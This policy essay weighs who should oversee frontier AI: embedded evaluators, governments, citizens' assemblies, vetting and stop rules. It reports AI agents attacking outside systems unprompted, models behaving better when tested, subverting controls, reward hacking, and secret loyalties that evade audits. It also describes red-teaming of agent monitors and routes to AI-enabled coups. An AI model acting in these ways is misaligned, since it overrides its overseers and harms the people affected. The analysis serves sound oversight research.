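Karpf objects to Amodei's September plan on similar grounds. He believes that Amodei has a conscience, but notes that Amodei's company is preparing to sell shares to the public, that every part of the plan benefits the company, and that the company can revise any part that gets in its way. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and threatens huge fines. He quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who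 says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR, the evaluation group Amodei named as an example, has over it.

He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If an evaluator with the same skills works alongside its staff for a fifth of that, Karpf expects the evaluator to apply for a job at Anthropic eventually. If the company's backers pay a matching salary instead, the evaluator depends on the people whose investment is at stake. Karpf compares such an evaluator to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. In its last full year as auditor, Andersen earned slightly more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it.

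This is a strong objection to letting companies appoint and pay their own overseers, but it applies less to having evaluators inside companies. Amodei's November proposals would put embedded evaluators into law, which would address the lack of government involvement. A public agency could also choose the evaluators, pay them from an industry levy and bar them from joining a company for some years after inspecting it, though it would still struggle to match company salaries.

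### One government

A government can force a company to obey its overseers, and in a democracy the voters can dismiss the government. Voters seem to want their government to act. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites polling in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. But Austin complains that a handful of executives and officials are settling these matters in private, without political accountability. Letting the same officials choose the overseers would address only the executives' role in this.

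Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent for one government controlling something this dangerous, and the precedent is not encouraging. Van Buuren's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* points out that every American president since 1945 has had sole legal authority to start a nuclear war. Richard Nixon boasted in 1974 that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later millions of people would be dead. Van Buuren's longer paper, *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, concludes that some nuclear strategies fit better with democracy than others, but that none fits well enough.

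A government that has promised to win the AI race will probably appoint overseers who want to win it. If the overseers' work is secret, voters may not learn until much later why they should vote the government out.

### A group of states

Rival countries are more likely to believe overseers they helped choose. But each country can veto anyone who might be inconvenient, which favours candidates who are acceptable to all because they are expected to do little.

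Strong members can also get rid of an overseer they dislike. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the head of the international organisation that inspects chemical weapons. The members had re-elected him unanimously two years earlier. The United States paid about a fifth of the budget and indicated that it might withhold the money. Forty-eight countries voted to dismiss him, seven voted against and 43 abstained. A tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful, but he had already been replaced.

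A rule that made dismissal harder would have protected Bustani, but it would protect a corrupt or incompetent overseer just as well. Any appointing body faces this trade-off, and it is especially awkward among states because the governments voting on whether to keep an inspector are also subject to inspection.

### A citizens' assembly drawn by lot

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and that neither companies nor governments would control. Their essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), treats the AI race as a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint would require both verification and a witness whom every side believes. They suggest the assembly as that witness because evaluators whom the companies engage, and who judge them against thresholds the companies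 set, can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

Landemore has proposed such assemblies before. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, she recalled suggesting, with John Tasioulas, that members selected from all over the world replace OpenAI's appointed directors or sit beside them. In Fortune (2023), she, Tang and Andrew Sorota proposed a version modelled on the Conference on the Future of Europe, which had four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens.

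In August, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* described a route to a global assembly. AI companies would first use their own models to question hundreds of millions of people, producing a rough draft of principles within months. People would then debate the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed their conclusions into a global one, ideally convened by the United Nations. Landemore admits that the companies' users are not a fair sample of humanity and that the models summarising their answers reflect a narrower range of values than people hold. The result would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained real weight over the decades, though many of its signatories violate it daily.

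The great attraction of a lottery is that nobody can pack it. If 63% of Americans favour a pause, a truly random panel of 100 has a better than 99% chance of starting with a majority in favour, whoever organises the draw. (In practice many people decline the invitation, so organisers have to correct for the kind of person who accepts.)

An organiser can still influence the members after the draw, through the briefings they receive and the options they are given. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes an American council of 100 representative citizens who would serve for two years and choose among competing constitutions, meaning written principles for how an AI should behave. They would first have three months of briefings, with materials compiled by experts in government and industry, and some of the constitutions would come from the leading AI companies.

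Global assemblies also tend to be vague. DemNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, acknowledges this and cites a global assembly on climate whose declaration included seven one-sentence statements. One of them was that governments must affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes a sensible division of labour between citizens' assemblies and officials. Assemblies are good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and at judging afterwards whether officials acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which needs speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes secrecy. In an emergency, officials would act within limits an assembly had already set.

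Under that division, an assembly should write the overseers' instructions and review their conduct, and somebody else should judge their technical ability. The assembly would need to keep meeting, because it couldn't dismiss an overseer after it had disbanded. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to temporary panels and too little to publics that endure.

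### Plato's guardians and Dahl's answer

All four bodies would choose a few people to decide for everyone else. The classic defence of this is Plato's *Republic*, which gives power to guardians, a small class trained to know what is good for the city and devoted to pursuing it. Plato's supporters point out that we let doctors treat us and pilots fly us because they know more than we do, and ask why government should be different. The guardians can count everyone's interests equally, since the argument only requires them to be better than other people at serving those interests.

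The best-known modern answer comes from the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who deliberately tested it on a hard case, nuclear weapons policy. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*, Dahl (1985) accepts that there is probably no better case for guardians, since few policies are as complicated and no other could harm so many people.

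Dahl begins with the moral questions. Officials in charge of nuclear weapons have to decide whether threatening a massacre is an acceptable way to prevent one, which targets are permissible, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Nothing in a physicist's or a general's training makes them better at such questions, and Dahl suspects that it may dull their moral sense. He imagines a choice between two strategies. The first gives a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill almost everyone in the United States. The second makes war more likely, but that war would kill only about a quarter of the population. Experts can help estimate the probabilities, but they have no special knowledge of how much worse it is to lose almost everyone than to lose a quarter.

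Overseers of a superintelligence project would face decisions that expert forecasts alone could not settle. Suppose building it now carries a 5% chance of extinction, and waiting carries a 20% chance that a hostile government builds it first. Even if every expert agreed on both figures, the choice would still depend on how bad life under that government would be compared with extinction.

Dahl also doubts experts within their own fields, because they must specialise narrowly and many of their judgements depend on untested assumptions about how the world works. American planners, for example, put several warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union copied them, as critics had predicted, and arms control became harder. In 1982 the centre that would warn of an attack on North America still had no reliable emergency power supply. Dahl cites a review of forecasting studies that found little or no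 advantage for experts over laypeople. He also cites experiments in which sophisticated people, just like naive ones, reversed their choice between two policies when the wording changed from lives saved to lives lost.

Guardians need virtue as well as knowledge. Dahl distinguishes authority that people delegate, and can take back, from authority that they surrender for good. If guardians with surrendered authority go bad, the only remedy is revolution. He adds that unchecked rulers tend to become foolish as well as corrupt, because their subordinates give them distorted information. No regime of self-declared guardians, he says, has found a satisfactory way to identify and train good ones, or to remove bad ones from the top. Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, asks who would choose the first guardians, and warns that if they then choose their successors, "like the members of a club", an aristocracy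 of talent may turn into an oligarchy of birth. Anthropic's trustees had the same rule for succession, though they served one-year terms and had far less power than a government.

Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, replies that governing takes virtues and abilities that some people inevitably have more of than others. That is surely true, but it leaves open who should decide which people those are, and what to do when that decision is wrong.

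### Central bankers and judges

A better reply to Dahl is that democracies already hand grave decisions to vetted experts. Central bankers can put many people out of work by raising interest rates, and judges can send people to prison for life. Their distance from public opinion is often useful, since a government facing an election wants low interest rates and a crowd may want an innocent man convicted. They also don't usually become despots. American federal judges serve for life, and in more than two centuries the Senate had removed only eight of them by 2025.

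Dahl's view is compatible with most of this. He thinks governments need experts but should keep them "on tap, not on top", although in *On Democracy* he sets aside the question of how to do both. In Britain, the government sets an inflation target and a committee at the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. A panel of AI overseers could work similarly if elected politicians, or an assembly, told it how much risk to accept.

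But the Bank's performance is easy to check because statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, and the committee can change course at its next meeting if it has made a mistake. There is no comparable measure of how far an AI's aims differ from its developers' intentions, and it may be impossible to withdraw a superintelligence after its release. Appointers can also read a judge's past rulings, but no candidate has ever overseen a superintelligence.

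The most important difference is in power. Judges have no army, and a legislature can repeal the law that establishes a central bank. Overseers who decide how a superintelligence is used might control something more powerful than the body entitled to dismiss them. Their authority would then be what Dahl calls surrendered, whatever the statute said.

The comparison with judges and central bankers supports giving vetted experts the power to inspect a project and stop it, but gives much less support to letting them decide what a finished superintelligence is for. A pause also needs trustworthy officials, because someone has to judge when it is safe to lift it. A bad official could do serious harm by keeping a useful technology from people for years or letting cheating go undetected, but would not control a superintelligence.

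### What vetting can measure

Vetting works best on a candidate's past. Investigators who grant security clearances look at debts, criminal records, foreign contacts and whether the candidate lied on the form. Nobody can say precisely how well these checks predict behaviour, partly because agencies don't hire the people they reject, so they never learn how many would have been loyal.

The failures are easier to study. Fuchs, the atomic spy, was already a communist when he passed his vetting, so investigators could have found his motive. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, when he was short of money. No investigator in 1962 could have found a motive he didn't yet have. He also passed two lie detector tests while he was spying.

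Rare offences are also very hard to screen for. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 report by the US National Research Council, gives an example with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. A polygraph test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail nearly 1,600 innocent people, while one set to fail only about 40 innocent people would miss eight of the spies. Appointers choosing nine overseers could spend months on each candidate, and could turn away many good ones and still fill the posts. But they would have to predict how somebody will behave with a kind of power that nobody has ever had.

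Whether power attracts dishonest people seems to depend on the job. In a 2017 paper, the economists Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang had students in India roll a die in private and paid them according to the numbers they claimed. Students who appeared to cheat were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Denmark, where corruption is rare, and found the opposite. In the Indian study, selecting the most able applicants would not have made the recruits more honest, but a simple test can reveal something about integrity, since government nurses who appeared to cheat at the game were also more likely to be fraudulently absent from work.

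Power also seems to change people. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues at the University of Lausanne published experiments in which volunteers acting as leaders divided money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more freedom over the split were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. Those who had scored well on an honesty test behaved better at first, but this did not last. Games for small sums are weak evidence about how overseeing a superintelligence would affect someone's character. Still, they suggest that appointers would gain more from short terms and regular review than from longer interviews.

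A larger panel also offers some protection. If each of nine overseers has a 5% chance of going bad, and the chances are independent, there is a 37% chance that at least one of them will. The chance that at least five will, enough for a majority, is only about one in 30,000. But the chances would not be independent, because the same people would have chosen all nine for the same reasons, and all nine would face the same temptation.

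### When the experts disagree

Even honest and able candidates disagree about how dangerous AI is, far more than central bankers disagree about interest rates. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI debate 11 sceptics for eight weeks. Neither group changed its view much. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but the worried experts are no less worried. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

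Most of the worried participants in the 2023 study were specialists in AI or related risks, and most of the sceptics had excellent records of forecasting other things. An appointer who requires expertise in AI will therefore tend to choose worried overseers, while one who requires a record of accurate forecasts will tend to choose sceptics, even though both requirements sound neutral.

Suppose a panel of nine has five worried members and four sceptics, each with the median view of their group. The panel's median estimate is 20%. Replacing one worried member with a sceptic lowers it to 0.12%. If the panel used the average instead, the same replacement would lower its estimate only from about 11% to about 9%. Averaging therefore makes a single seat matter much less, but it doesn't protect against an appointer who fills every seat from one side.

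The appointer can do that honestly. A founder who thinks the sceptics are complacent will leave them out in good faith, and so will a minister who thinks the worried experts are hysterical. The public also can't count on experts to be tentative about their views. Dahl quotes the mathematician John Kemeny, who led the presidential inquiry into the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and met distinguished scientists whose beliefs bordered on the religious. They stated as certain what they knew to be only small possibilities.

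Setting the acceptable risk in advance, as Xiyue's division of labour would allow, doesn't solve this. An assembly could choose any limit between 0.12% and 20%, and the panel's majority would still decide whether the project exceeded it. It might be fairer for each camp to nominate half the members, as each side in a commercial arbitration chooses an arbitrator. The panel would then often deadlock, and the outcome would depend on the rule for deadlocks. On the views recorded in 2023, the project would stop if both halves had to agree that it was safe before it could continue, but it would carry on if both had to agree that it was dangerous before it could be stopped.

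## What expert scrutiny can catch, and who can say stop

Even an honest, able and balanced panel can act only on dangers it can see. Some are fairly easy to see. An inspector with a pass and a few weeks can find out whether a company monitors its AI agents, or whether it ran the tests it promised to run. It is much harder to find out whether a model that behaves well in every test has aims its developers didn't intend. To have a chance at either, overseers need:

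- access to models during training and to the company's internal use of them, as well as to finished products
- independence from the company, both in money and in what they may publish
- enough time to finish before the company moves on to its next model
- a written standard, agreed in advance, that a model must meet before work continues
- authority to halt the work if the model doesn't meet it.

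Outside evaluators have much better access to the leading companies than they had a year ago, but their job is still to report, and the company decides whether to halt.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best argument for giving outside evaluators access during training is the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, including Hugging Face's, without anyone asking them to. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that testing the final version could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that a misaligned model could do serious harm inside a company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Models may also recognise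 a test and behave better during it. Apollo, which specialises in testing for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in this conclusion because it has since become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports it.

Nobody had an established way to investigate such an accident. On 28 July, the evaluation group METR published a guide to the questions outside investigators should answer and the access they might need. The United States has no AI equivalent of its air accident investigators, who can examine the wreckage even if the airline objects.

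METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports on three weeks of tests by two researchers with deep access, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group. They found several gaps in the system that OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents. When they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It now monitors every such run for its most capable models. The researchers found an important gap and OpenAI closed it, which is good evidence that scrutiny can catch faulty procedures.

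It is less clear that outsiders hear about accidents in time. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Overseers who depended on the same disclosures would have learned of the breach three months late.

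### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators have employee-like access, which lets them observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk directly to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic started giving a METR team this kind of access in October. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its published conclusions. However, Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Readers may therefore see METR's conclusions without all the evidence for them.

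This arrangement has some track record. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating research and development. It published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to change the public report along similar lines. In November, a METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work raised concern about how close the leading companies were to recursive self-improvement. Overseers would need that kind of information, which is hard to get from outside the companies.

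OpenAI has been more restrictive. Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with a limited task:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
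- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
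- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers these credible choices and is glad that OpenAI made them voluntarily. He also thinks the programme clearly falls short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale says that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

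Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These rights are useful because readers will at least know which questions Apollo couldn't answer, but they would be much less useful to a panel that had to vote the next day.

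Time is also a problem. Apollo's four months exceed the 60 to 90 days of Amodei's proposed speed limit, and Transluce's six weeks are three times as long as Anthropic's 14-day version. Evaluators can do some of the work before a model is finished, but a two-week wait leaves little time to investigate an unexpected finding.

No one has settled who should pay the evaluators, either. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, yet Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluation. Accenture also makes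 money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a damning report could hurt the rest of its business, much the same problem Arthur Andersen had with Enron.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends some of these practices to other companies. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general and told federal agencies the same day to do likewise. The accord covers today's most advanced models. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

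1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and in use. They should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

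This structure is sensible and resembles the one banks use. But a bank that ignores its supervisors can lose its licence, while the accord creates no new legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord does allow that governments may eventually turn its measures into law.

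It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January as well. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

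Oddly, a company could hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check, and the company will write those standards itself. An auditor can still do useful work by finding controls that the company has documented but not implemented. But if the company's own standard allows it to continue training a dangerous model, an auditor who checks compliance will find nothing wrong.

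### Deciding whether to proceed

None of the accord's four layers includes a test for when to stop. The most detailed one comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, who asked experts how the US government could run a single project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in every cognitive area. The project's leaders would have to stay willing to abandon the goal of building it quickly if good evidence showed that they couldn't do so safely. The process would go roughly like this:

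1. Technical staff report on a model at regular intervals, whenever its effective compute has grown by a set factor, and whenever it shows one of a list of worrying abilities. The level that triggers a report is well below the level that stops the work.
2. Any member of the technical staff who suspects an imminent danger can halt training. They need to go through only one designated colleague, who keeps away from the model in case it has learned to manipulate people.
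3. Whoever called the halt has to justify it, perhaps within an hour. If the threat looks credible, it goes to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Longer halts need more senior approval, and the President can also order one.
4. The technical team presents a safety case before training starts, after the first main stage of training, before anyone uses the model internally, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe.
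5. A separate team, with no responsibility for managing the risks, estimates the probability of a catastrophe.
6. The board votes, and the project moves on only if a supermajority agrees.

The last rule requires a supermajority to proceed when a panel is divided. If the threshold were two thirds on a panel of nine, six members would have to vote to proceed, so four worried members could hold the project where it was. The burden of proof would be on the builders to show that the next step was safe.

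The first rule depends on how often reports arrive. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's policy was to rerun its tests after every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows fourteenfold a year, as it has recently, those increases take about three, six and eight months. Much can change in eight months, which is a good reason to require quarterly reports as well.

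Several checkpoints are safer than one, but perhaps by less than it seems. Suppose each of four checkpoints has a 70% chance of catching a dangerous model. If their mistakes are independent, fewer than 1% of dangerous models will get through all four. But if dangerous models recognise tests and behave well in every one, a mistake at the first checkpoint is likely to recur at the others, and up to 30% could get through. This is a strong reason to use different kinds of evidence at each checkpoint, including studies of the model's inner workings and records of how it was trained.

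A safety case for a nuclear reactor can include numerical estimates of risk. American regulators require designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI much more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and concludes that watertight safety cases may not be possible by the time a project can train such models, so pauses are likely to be necessary. A vetted group that followed these rules honestly would therefore probably have to pause too, and it could do so without falling behind only if it had a long lead or an agreement with its rivals.

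Congress would give the board's decisions legal force, which is unusual for a panel of experts. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees America's nuclear weapons plants, can require the Department of Energy to respond to its recommendations but not to accept them. In 1945 four physicists advised the committee considering how to use the atomic bomb, but they weren't full members and their advice wasn't binding. Many scientists on the project also disagreed with that advice.

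The board would judge only whether the next step was technically safe. The government would decide whether to abandon the goal, and if it did, it would need an alternative. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends that a Department of Energy national laboratory start developing ways to verify a treaty while the main project is still running. The laboratory could do this outside the secret part of the project and work with other countries. This is one of the best ideas in the proposal, because leaders are more likely to consider signing a treaty they can already verify.

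Safety and strategy would be hard to keep separate. As Hastings-Woodhouse concedes, a board member who fears that China will soon catch up may tolerate more risk without realizing it. The same person might have voted to stop on the same evidence a year earlier.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Every step of this process depends on employees being willing to report problems they notice. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

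OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

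The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company has good reasons to protect its secrets, and an employee could easily share too much with an evaluator in good faith. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, employees who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, and who aren't sure what they may say, will probably tell evaluators less. OpenAI's list of approved employees could help, since the people on it know they have permission, but OpenAI decides who is on it.

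Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a better way to handle disagreements, borrowed from America's nuclear regulator. Three people with relevant expertise, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, review the complaint and must reach a decision. A colleague can present the case so that the employee stays anonymous, and the employee can appeal. She would also protect anyone who had a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The current rule for government contractors covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", which would be hard to prove when experts disagree about whether there is any danger.

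### How well experts and AIs judge safety research

Even overseers with access, time, authority and frank colleagues have to judge whether the safety work is any good. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a related skill in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced safety researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements, revised their scores and said how confident they were. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers strongly preferred one.

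They estimate that a human researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The test had only 92 pairs, so the model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way and may have been little better than chance. Newer models haven't clearly improved on it. Sarah Wang reran the test in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, and found two of them near chance and one below it.

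The human score isn't very reassuring either. Even on pairs selected for strong preferences, a researcher would disagree with the others almost a quarter of the time, and presumably more often on the cases that Baig and colleagues filtered out. Experts who agree could also share a mistake.

The greatest danger for a panel that relies on AI advice is that every member asks the same model. Suppose nine members each have a 77% chance of preferring the better of two proposals and err independently. A majority will then choose the better one about 97% of the time. If all nine defer to one AI that is right 60% of the time, the panel will also be right 60% of the time, but its unanimous vote will look convincing. Real experts' mistakes aren't independent, so 97% is too high, but a panel would still do better if its members wrote down their own views before reading the AI's.

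They should also be careful with well-written advice. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by six AI models with papers that human researchers went on to publish. Experts reviewed some of each without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely they seemed to succeed. Readers who treat clear writing as a sign of clear thinking will therefore tend to overrate AI advice.

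AIs are much better at safety work when somebody can measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known problems in other models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues stress that they had an objective test of whether a fix worked, and that on tasks without one, an AI's mistakes could get past the humans checking it.

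A panel can sensibly ask an AI to search millions of records for signs of deception, since people can check whatever it finds. The panel should be much more reluctant to ask an AI whether a new model is safe to release, because nobody can easily check the answer and that AI may be the model under review or closely related to it.

### Secrecy against openness

More reviewers would help, but a project that wants to stay ahead has good reasons to keep them out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a small secret project is likely to convince itself, wrongly, that its AI is safe. Its members have put years of work into the system and are under pressure to finish, and colleagues who were more worried may have left. Outside critics can't point out mistakes in an argument they haven't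 read.

The number of reviewers can matter a great deal. Suppose each has a 2% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, and they work independently. Twenty insiders then have a 33% chance of finding it, while two hundred reviewers have a 98% chance. But this assumes that outsiders see as much as insiders do. If outsiders get a summary with the important parts blacked out, adding another thousand may help very little.

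The usual reply is that openness speeds up rivals, who are only a few months behind the best companies. If publication let a rival make up two months of a three-month lead, the careful group would have one month left for safety work. Anthropic similarly says it doesn't publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

A project can avoid part of this conflict by publishing its test results, accidents and safety cases while keeping its weights and training methods secret. Outsiders can learn a lot from a record of what went wrong, and rivals can't build a model with it. But answering the most important safety questions can require the secret information too. At OpenAI, Apollo is investigating, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their controls. To find out, Apollo needs to know how OpenAI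 trained them, which is also what a rival would most like to know.

Embedded evaluators are a compromise, because they can see the secrets but publish only their conclusions. They are a large improvement at a company that would otherwise let nobody in. Still, six evaluators are only a few more people checking the work, and after months in the same offices they may begin to share the assumptions of the people around them. A project could reduce that risk by bringing in a second team that hadn't spoken to the first.

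Openness is also less risky when rivals aren't racing. If an agreement let inspectors into every large data centre, a country could publish a safety method with less worry that someone would use it to overtake. Some algorithms would still be too dangerous to publish, because they could help people outside the agreement. But a group trying to stay ahead has to keep almost everything secret, and both the value of its secrets and the danger of its mistakes grow as it gets closer to superintelligence.

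## How control by a few could be abused, and what limits it

Most safety testing is meant to catch an AI that disobeys. If the testing works and the finished AI does whatever its owners ask, the danger then comes from the owners. A superintelligence that obeyed a dictator perfectly would count as a success for alignment research, even though it would be a disaster for nearly everyone else.

### Why rulers have needed other people

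In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up after four days. In December 2024, the president of South Korea, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers voted to end martial law less than three hours later. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had been slow to carry out their orders.

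AI could do the work of the people who refused. Kokotajlo said on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans".

A plot would also be easier to keep secret. If it needs 50 people and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is only 8%. If it needs three people and many obedient AIs, that chance is 86%.

Governments depend on their citizens' work as well as their obedience. Hadshar (2025) points out in *Extreme power concentration* that healthy and contented people pay more tax and are less likely to rebel, so even a selfish government has some reason to look after them. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would largely disappear, and a general strike would no longer be a threat. AI officials could also go on enforcing a dictator's wishes indefinitely after the dictator died.

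No government could replace its whole army or civil service with AI today, and mature democracies almost never have coups. But the old limits on power could weaken long before they disappear. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that the features that help authoritarian rule, such as merged databases and gaps in oversight, appear in democracies too. These features don't depend on especially accurate or advanced AI.

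### Three routes to a power seizure

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state.

The most open way to abuse control of AI is to make it loyal to a particular leader. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the president even when the orders are illegal. This requires no secrecy, and the people who design the system may only want a clear chain of command. The president wouldn't need to automate the whole army. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize a country, because they persuaded the other forces not to intervene.

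An AI developer, or someone inside the company, could also train an AI to behave normally in tests while secretly serving one person. A government might then buy that AI and use it in ministries and weapons. The AI could pass its loyalty on to later models, since AI now does much of the work of building its successors. Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted narrow loyalties in small models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Tests from the outside mostly missed the loyalties, but checks of the training data found them. Overseers therefore need to see the training data, which companies are reluctant to show anyone.

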